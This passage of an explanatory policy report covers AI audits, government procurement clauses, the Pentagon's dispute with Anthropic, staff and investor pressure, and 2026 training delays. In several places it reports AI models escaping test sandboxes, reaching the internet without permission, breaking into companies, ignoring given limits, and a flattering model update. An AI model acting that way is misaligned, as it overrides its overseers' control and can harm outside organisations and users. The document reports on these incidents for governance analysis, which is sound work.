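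METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they worked up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

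METR's most relevant finding for audits was that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. Nobody outside the company could have discovered the understatement from published documents.

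Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that passages were missing and whether a conclusion depended on them, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

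Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing what drove the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is fair, but a developer could use it to hide almost anything embarrassing about its research. Letting a government body read the full report would solve much of this problem without making the roadmap public. thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to demand the information by subpoena.

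The review also had no automatic consequence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of whether it had. An embedded evaluator can tell the public that a developer has broken its own rules, but under the present arrangement the developer decides how to respond.

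On November 30 Amodei proposed that government agencies or licensed private organisations test frontier models. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block both releases and internal use if the risks were unacceptable. Evaluators inside the companies could then report to someone with the power to act.

### Whether audits protect large companies

Critics argue that rules like these help the leading companies. An audit costs roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one. A $5 million audit would take a quarter of the revenue of a startup that earned $20 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's. Large developers can also influence the rules. Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 partly in response to concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, according to the radio station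 Rewind 93.5. In California, engineers from competing AI companies will sit on the working groups that advise on standards.

Illinois addresses the concern about cost by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. For a developer at that threshold, a $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue, which is a real expense but unlikely to keep a serious competitor out. However, the exemption could miss a dangerous model, because a developer can build one before it earns much money. A better threshold might depend on the model's capabilities, with public funds paying for small developers' audits.

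Certificates can also help new companies. Customers who know nothing about a startup tend to choose a famous brand, even if the startup's product is safer. A trusted test result lets the startup prove that its product is safer, and costs far less than building a reputation over years. This only works if the standard measures how the product behaves, because a standard that mostly rewards paperwork favours the company with the largest compliance department.

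## What public and corporate buyers can require

A certificate affects sales only if buyers ask for it. Large buyers can ask for much more because they write their own contracts, and a supplier that wants the business must accept the terms or negotiate. Governments also buy systems that make decisions about people who had no say in choosing the systems, so purchasing rules can protect them where ordinary customers would ignore them.

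### How a purchase rule changes a product

Suppose an agency wants an AI system to sort benefit claims, and two vendors bid. Vendor A scores 100 on price and 50 on safety, while vendor B scores 90 and 95. If the agency gives safety a weight of w and price a weight of 1 − w, A's total is 100 − 50w and B's is 90 + 5w. B wins only if w is more than about 18%. At a weight of 10%, A wins by 95 to 90.5 despite its much lower safety score.

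The agency could instead reject any system that scores below 80 on safety, which excludes A however cheap it is. But a minimum doesn't reward anyone for exceeding it. When price decides between the remaining bidders, B has a reason to let its safety score fall from 95 to 80 if that saves money. Giving safety a weight in the overall score rewards every extra point. At a weight of 30%, A would have to raise its safety score from 50 to about 72 to tie with B without cutting its price. An agency can use both rules to exclude the worst systems and reward improvement above the minimum.

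Scores only affect who wins the contract, so the agency also needs terms that give the vendor a reason to stay safe afterwards. In a warranty, the vendor promises not to exceed a stated failure rate and pays if it does. Incident-reporting terms require the vendor to tell the agency when something goes wrong, and the agency can use those reports in its next tender. A vendor that expects to lose the contract whenever it reports an incident will be tempted to hide incidents, so the heaviest penalties should be for late or missing reports.

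The agency can also tie payment to measured reliability, for example by withholding 10% of each month's fee if more than 1% of the claims it checks contain an error. It has to check enough claims, because with small samples a vendor's pay depends too much on luck, which weakens its reason to improve. If the agency checked 200 claims a month, three errors would trigger the penalty, and a vendor with a true error rate of 0.5% would lose the money in about 8% of months. If it checked 2,000, the same vendor would lose the money in fewer than 1% of months.

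### What governments ask for

The basic American rules come from two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. Before an agency uses AI for something "high-impact", such as deciding who gets benefits, it must test the system and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system and make sure people can intervene. M-25-22, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum, covers buying. It calls for contracts that let agencies keep testing what they have bought and bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Agencies do the checking themselves, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the high-impact requirements.

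In December 2025 a third memorandum, M-26-04, required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card, which summarises how a model was built and tested. These documents mostly provide evidence about accuracy and bias, and little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

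The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has turned this policy into a contract clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It also said the system must not refuse requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though the vendor wouldn't have to retrain its model. Yet it required vendors to tell the government within seven days if they materially weakened a model's safety guardrails. GSA apparently wanted guardrails to stay in place, as long as they didn't block any lawful government use.

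After heavy industry criticism, GSA pulled back from the broad licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on October 19. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer accurately and express uncertainty. They must still report weakened guardrails within seven days. The government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend a model at any time. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that vendors must report security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and let officials oversee the model and trace the steps it took.

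The right to test is the most promising part, because the result doesn't depend on the vendor's paperwork. But an agency with no testers may never use it. The March draft also let the government keep its test questions and methods secret, which would make the tests harder to game.

A group of European public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model contract clauses for AI. The version for high-risk systems, updated in March 2025, requires the supplier to manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, allow human oversight and meet accuracy levels that the parties write into an annex. The buyer may audit the supplier or send an independent auditor. The clauses are voluntary and leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a city that wants to pay less for an inaccurate system has to add that term itself.

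Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that help make decisions about people, whether the government builds or buys them. A department fills in a questionnaire that places the system in one of four impact levels, then publishes the result. Every level above the lowest requires peer review, and in the top two a person must make the final decision. A department that buys a proprietary system must secure the right to test it. But departments score their own questionnaires, and they have a reason to describe their safeguards generously, because good enough answers about safeguards cut the risk score by 15%. A system that scored 58% would drop to about 49%, which moves it from the third level to the second and removes the requirement that a person make the final decision.

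| Rule | Evidence of safety | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memoranda | Tests and impact assessments for high-impact uses, and vendors' documents | The agency that uses the system |
| GSA clause | Incident reports, notice of weaker guardrails, records of the model's steps | The government, if it chooses to test |
| EU model clauses (voluntary) | Technical documents, logs and agreed accuracy levels | The buyer or its auditor, if it chooses to audit |
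| Canada's directive | A published questionnaire, with testing before use | The department, with peer reviewers above the lowest level |

None of the four sets a minimum safety score for a model or a weight for safety relative to price, so vendor A could comply with all of them and still beat vendor B.

### The terms that Anthropic refused

Buyers can also object to a supplier's safety restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later made a version for them called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's rules were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they banned mass surveillance of Americans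 and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have considered these bans a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

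That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and that the military couldn't do without it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

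Anthropic's first reason was that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it said AI made things possible that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. It also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers.

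The Pentagon's main reason was that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its bans, but a commander under attack can't wait for that call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product they depend on (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

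Anthropic may have been right that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon may still have been right that this was its decision to make. But such a disagreement is a good reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, and a poor reason to punish Anthropic.

### The designation and two court cases

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors not to do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within hours, Axios reported, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement gives the military a lot of discretion, including to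 surveil Americans.

Anthropic received formal notices under two different laws on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. This is hard to reconcile with his memorandum from two days earlier, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Because disputes under each law go to a different court, Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C.

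Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. According to the court, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not change Claude or shut it down after delivery. By the summer, the government's concern had shifted to the possibility that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Yet the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before using it. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

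The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on September 25 it upheld it by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said the law in this case depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, so the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the contract allowed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

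The majority's fear has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency wasn't using Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A refusal trained into a model is harder to foresee than a contract term. But testing should find many such refusals before they matter, and every leading developer trains its models to refuse something. Anthropic told the court that the majority's reading could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

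The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference between the rulings, but not all of it, because the Washington judges also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Contractors can still use Claude for other work, and the rest of the government can still buy it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, says the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

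### How much pressure the Pentagon could apply

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of the $65 billion annual revenue rate the company reached in July. If the Pentagon had simply taken its business elsewhere, Anthropic would have lost very little revenue.

The ban on dealing with military contractors was a much bigger threat. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It had an interest in giving a high figure, but the government didn't rebut the estimate in the California case. Even a loss of $2 billion would have been 20 times the Pentagon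 agreement's maximum annual revenue.

Anthropic kept its two bans and its sales still grew quickly, helped a little by the public sympathy that sent Claude up the App Store charts. But Lin's order suspended the worst of the penalty within a month. A smaller developer with half its sales in defence might not have survived even that month, and might reasonably decide never to impose such a ban. In this case, the buyer with the most power over the contract wanted to remove a protection for people outside it.

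Governments could instead use the same power to promote safety. An agency that set a minimum standard against jailbreaks, as FAR.AI suggests, could require its contractors to apply it too. A developer whose model fell short would then have to fix it or lose far more business than the agency's alone.

### What companies ask their suppliers

Before buying from a vendor, a company's security and legal staff usually send it a questionnaire, ask for certificates and sometimes run a trial. The questions tend to cover where the vendor stores data, who can read it, whether the vendor trains models on it and how soon it reports a breach. Many companies now add questions about AI errors and human oversight. The vendor supplies most of the answers, and the buyer seldom has the staff to check them.

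Buyers' requirements can change what developers build. Anthropic redesigned its 30-day data rule in response to customers' demands and built Claude Gov to meet a buyer's needs. Claude Gov's monitoring can score risky prompts but can't block them, and Anthropic never sees the scores. In both cases, the resulting safeguards interfered less with customers.

Public examples of a corporate questionnaire making a model safer for outsiders are harder to find. Assessments are confidential, so unpublished examples may exist. But companies mostly ask about losses they could suffer themselves, and there is little reason to expect such questions to improve protection for outsiders.

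The Pentagon's process for approving Claude is more demanding than a questionnaire. Testers give each new model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. A large bank could do the same with its own tasks, and a developer whose models kept failing would have a clear reason to improve them.

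Public rules could also make corporate contracts stronger. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that under GSA's final clause, a contractor that builds its product on another company's model is still responsible for meeting the requirements. To meet them, the contractor needs the developer to report incidents and changes to the model. If hundreds of contractors ask for the same notices, a developer may find it easier to send them to all its business customers.

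### Small suppliers and box-ticking

A small contractor may not be able to get those notices. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause. But its contract with that developer was a standard online form it couldn't negotiate. If the company knowingly certified something false, the government could sue it for three times the government's losses.

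GSA has since reduced the burden. The final clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into or comes out of the model, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). If the government ends a contract because the vendor breached it, the vendor can't be made to pay more than 25% of the order's value toward removing the system.

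As with audits, the fixed costs of compliance are still hardest on small companies. Agencies could reduce these costs by sharing assessments, as they already do for cloud security under the FedRAMP programme. The developer would submit each version of its model for testing once, and the 200-person company would only have to show that its own product didn't weaken the model's safeguards. Agencies could also set lower requirements for a chatbot that helps people find forms than for a system that decides who gets benefits.

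Sharing assessments would make box-ticking worse if the assessments were mostly paperwork. GSA lets contractors use a subcontractor's own statements and existing audit or certification documents to show that they have vetted it. This takes little effort, but the documents may contain little information about how the model behaves.

A better approach is to ask fewer questions and check some of the answers. Suppose a vendor saves $100,000 by claiming to have run tests it skipped, and the agency checks one bidder in five. Lying stops being profitable once the penalty exceeds $500,000. For many vendors, a ban from the next few tenders would cost more than that.

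Agencies could also publish how each version of a model scores on their tests while keeping the questions secret. Small companies and town councils, which can't afford to test a model themselves, could then require a minimum score or give safety a weight when choosing what to buy. A developer that improved its model to win one large federal contract would also have a better score to show these smaller buyers.

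## Whether staff and investors hold developers to safety

Most buyers ask about losses they could suffer themselves, so pressure to protect other people may have to come from a developer's staff or from the investors who pay for its computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) uses recruits as his main example of how the race to the top works, and says only that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect.

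### Where researchers choose to work

He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice.

He doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check this. The recruits are also passing on a message because their new boss asked them to. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that some candidates cite safety to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The public would benefit while that mistake lasted.

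The best-known figures on staff movement come from the 2025 talent report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still at the company after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

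These figures fit Amodei's account, but they also fit other explanations. If SignalFire compared raw numbers of moves, the result depends partly on the size of each company. If one developer has 3,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and each loses 2% of them to the other every year, 60 people move one way and 20 the other, although neither company is more attractive. A company hiring quickly also takes in more people from everywhere, and Anthropic has grown from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to more than 5,000. SignalFire itself attributed much of the result to the freedom Anthropic allows its staff.

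Money is another reason employees stay. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its equity. That averages $44 million each, though early employees probably hold most of it. People rarely give up that much money, whatever they think of the company's safety work.

A better test would be to follow people who had offers from two developers at similar pay, ask them beforehand what mattered to them, and see which offer they took. The developers' recruiters could supply most of this information. The data would also have to be recent, because SignalFire's figures predate both Anthropic's listing and its quarrel with many of its former admirers.

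### When employees object

Employees can overturn a company's decision if nearly all of them agree and they have somewhere else to go. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the employees stood to profit from a planned share sale. Employees could use the same power to promote safety, but on that occasion they defeated a board that was trying to restrain its chief executive.

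Protests about safety have been smaller. In July 2026, AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on the speed of AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt.

Within days Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Its title closely resembles that of the employees' letter, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes the essay as a response to Coxon. But the first reason Amodei gives is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. The July break-ins also preceded the essay. Employees may well have influenced the essay's timing and title, but it's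 much harder to say whether he would have written it without them.

Altman told OpenAI staff that month that he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to several pressures that again came at once: resignations, former researchers' warnings and the disclosures about agents escaping their test environments.

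The best sign that employees changed a decision is OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI halted the model because its researchers raised safety concerns. In April 2025, by contrast, the company released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. Unlike those testers, the researchers in 2026 could point to internal tests, which had found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. They also raised their concerns after a summer of embarrassing break-ins. Objections from staff seem to count for more when they come with evidence and when managers are already worried.

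Resigning in protest is costly, and it leaves the company with one fewer internal critic. Employees who stay now also have a financial reason to keep quiet. If an employee with the average $44 million holding believed that a public protest would lower the share price by 5%, she would expect to lose $2.2 million by speaking up.

Anthropic is also losing the goodwill of people it used to recruit. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, but that gives him no obvious reason to single out Anthropic. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its offices. If safety-minded researchers stop applying, it will hurt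 Anthropic only if they are hard to replace, and it won't give other developers an example to copy unless those researchers join a more careful company. Some will probably go to nonprofits or government instead, which puts no recruiting pressure on any developer.

### Promises dropped and training delayed

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in a safety policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and Jared Kaplan again blamed the competition. The decision did Anthropic little measurable harm, since its sales kept growing.

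OpenAI already had a similar provision. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company's policy therefore depends partly on how careless its competitors are, which is close to the opposite of what one would expect in a race to the top.

Later in the year, the two companies acted more cautiously than their policies required of them in a race. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for testing models. In September the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* traces that pause to an internal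 model that got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A few days later, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The pause may have hurt OpenAI less than that suggests, because the company was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, and computers that aren't training a model can serve customers. Still, its rival Anthropic did not wait, and launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led to the pause. OpenAI itself announced more powerful models in the following months, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*.

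Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses. Mathur reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects.

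The company also began a trial in which it will wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve future models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. The sacrifice looks bigger given METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, since six weeks now would be worth twelve at the old speed. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and some of its results will improve the January run.

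Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", Scripps News reported. The release pause may hurt sales sooner than the training delay will. However, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier and had just raised about $107 billion, so it could afford to wait.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, makes two good objections. First, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training begin, so the public has only Anthropic's word for the length of the delay. Second, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of October 26, which listed among the risks to investors that it was putting off pretraining "for more than a month". The newsletter accepts that the schedule really changed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal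 risk.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. OpenAI published its essay on keeping people in control the same day as Amodei's. In it, the company called for shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind, but announced no new delay.

Rivalry weakened a written promise in February but did not prevent delays later in the year. OpenAI stopped after failures it could not ignore, and Anthropic slowed down when it was rich and close to the lead. Neither case shows what a developer would do if it were short of money and a few weeks behind its rivals.

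### The jump in Anthropic's share price

Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on November 30 to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company had been publicly traded for eleven days, and its price had moved a great deal for other reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83.00 | Anthropic sets the offer price |
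| November 19 | $97.17 at the close | First day of trading |
| November 25 | Below $83 at the close | A volatile period for AI shares |
| November 27 | $91.88 at the close | Up about 11% ahead of an index change |
| November 30 | $106.45 at the close | The delay, the index change and a finding about encryption |
| December 3 | $121.04 at the close | Sixth rise in a row |

The index change is a strong rival explanation. MSCI, whose indexes many funds follow, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading on November 30. Funds that track an index have to buy what is in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains, and their buying pushes up the price. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares were up more than 3% before the market opened that Monday. They were up about 7% at the open,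 so more than half of the day's gain came later, when many of the funds would have been buying.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some experts thought the claims were overblown, but on Monday the company disclosed that unreleased models had helped develop a new algorithm related to one kind of encryption. An investor could have taken the disclosure as a sign of how good the next Claude will be.

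Even Amodei's essay contained good news for Anthropic's shareholders. He wrote that the company was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Some investors may have sold Salesforce and bought Anthropic because of this passage.

The rise also seems too large for the delay to have been its main cause. Based on the market value in MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), the rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, equal to nearly three years of sales at July's rate. It is hard to believe that investors valued six weeks of extra safety work anywhere near that much, especially when the company had disclosed most of that work in its prospectus a month before.

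Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news on a share price from everything else. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract that movement from the share's actual return on the day. The remainder is called the abnormal return. For example, if a company's shares usually move twice as much as the market and the market rises 1%, economists subtract 2% from the shares' return that day.

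Estimating a share's normal price movements usually takes months of data. Before November 30, Anthropic had only five daily changes in closing price. Suppose the typical change was about 7%, a reasonable guess for a share that lost 15% in four days and then gained 11% in one. With a year of data, a rise of 14% would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With five observations, the rise would have to be about 21%, so even the full 15.9% would not be significant.

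A good study would also need the minute the essay appeared and the price movement just afterwards, before other news could affect it. It would need many announcements of delays, from several companies, on days with no other news. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so for now there are few companies to study. Even a clear positive result could have more than one explanation. Investors might like a delay because it reduces the risk of an expensive accident, or because they expect that the rules Amodei wants would hold back his competitors.

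Shareholders may have more influence through control of the company than through the share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its social mission. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over holding back a model. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who doubts that the trust will matter much, because it has no say in daily decisions.

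This arrangement makes the founders' views unusually important. It protects Anthropic's safety work from impatient investors for as long as the founders want it to, and gives other shareholders who care about safety little power to insist on it.

### How much computing power goes to safety

A developer's spending should be harder to fake than its essays. Anthropic's figure for safety, from a sample week in July, is about 6% of the computing power it uses for AI research, which excludes the computing power that runs Claude for customers. If research used half of Anthropic's total computing power, safety's share of that total would be about 3%. The sample week may also have been unusual.

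Deciding what counts as safety is harder still, because some safety work also improves the product. A filter that screens customers' requests for help with weapons is a safety measure, but it runs while the model serves customers, so a figure that covers only research could miss it.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superhuman AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be less than 7% of the total in 2024 and about 2% in 2025. Even so, Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that May, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike soon joined Anthropic.

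So the 6% and the 20% can't be compared, and investors and recruits can't use either to judge which company takes safety more seriously. A useful figure would cover a whole year, list the kinds of work included, and separately count work that a developer would have done anyway to please customers. An outside auditor could check it without seeing research secrets. A high share wouldn't prove that the work was good, but staff and shareholders could treat a falling share as a warning and act on it.

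### Rivals that publish nothing

Staff and investors can't respond to risks they never hear about. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. xAI published a report in August. The criticism may have helped, though European rules that call for such documents took effect the same month.

Disclosure also depends on how thoroughly a developer looks for incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before reporting its July break-ins, and a company that reviewed none would have had nothing to report. According to KTVU, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. In the four months before the newspaper asked, competition had not led Google to disclose the break-ins.

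OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. This fairly describes the problem in race models and supports requiring all developers to publish their safety practices, but it is also a convenient complaint for a company that would rather not go first.

### Whether slowing down together protects the leaders

Both companies want common rules, and their critics think a cartel is forming. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objects that regulation for companies with "armies of lawyers" lets the leading companies write the rules and keep new competitors out. He also thinks Amodei gives too little thought to who would control the regulator.

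An agreement to slow down is risky if the companies make it themselves. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a private pact could also keep prices high or drive out a newcomer. OpenAI's proposal raises another concern because it suggests setting capability thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer that helps choose the measure can choose one on which it does well.

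This objection applies less to a waiting period set by law, because the wait falls mainly on whichever company is ahead. In Anthropic's 14-day trial, only models that advance the frontier have to wait. If Congress wrote the longer version the same way, a follower could use its newest model immediately and would gain up to 90 days on the leader in each round. Security requirements, like audits, would burden small companies more.

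Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have obeyed every rule. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite of both. Anthropic could still gain from rules that suit its way of working, as David Sacks has argued.

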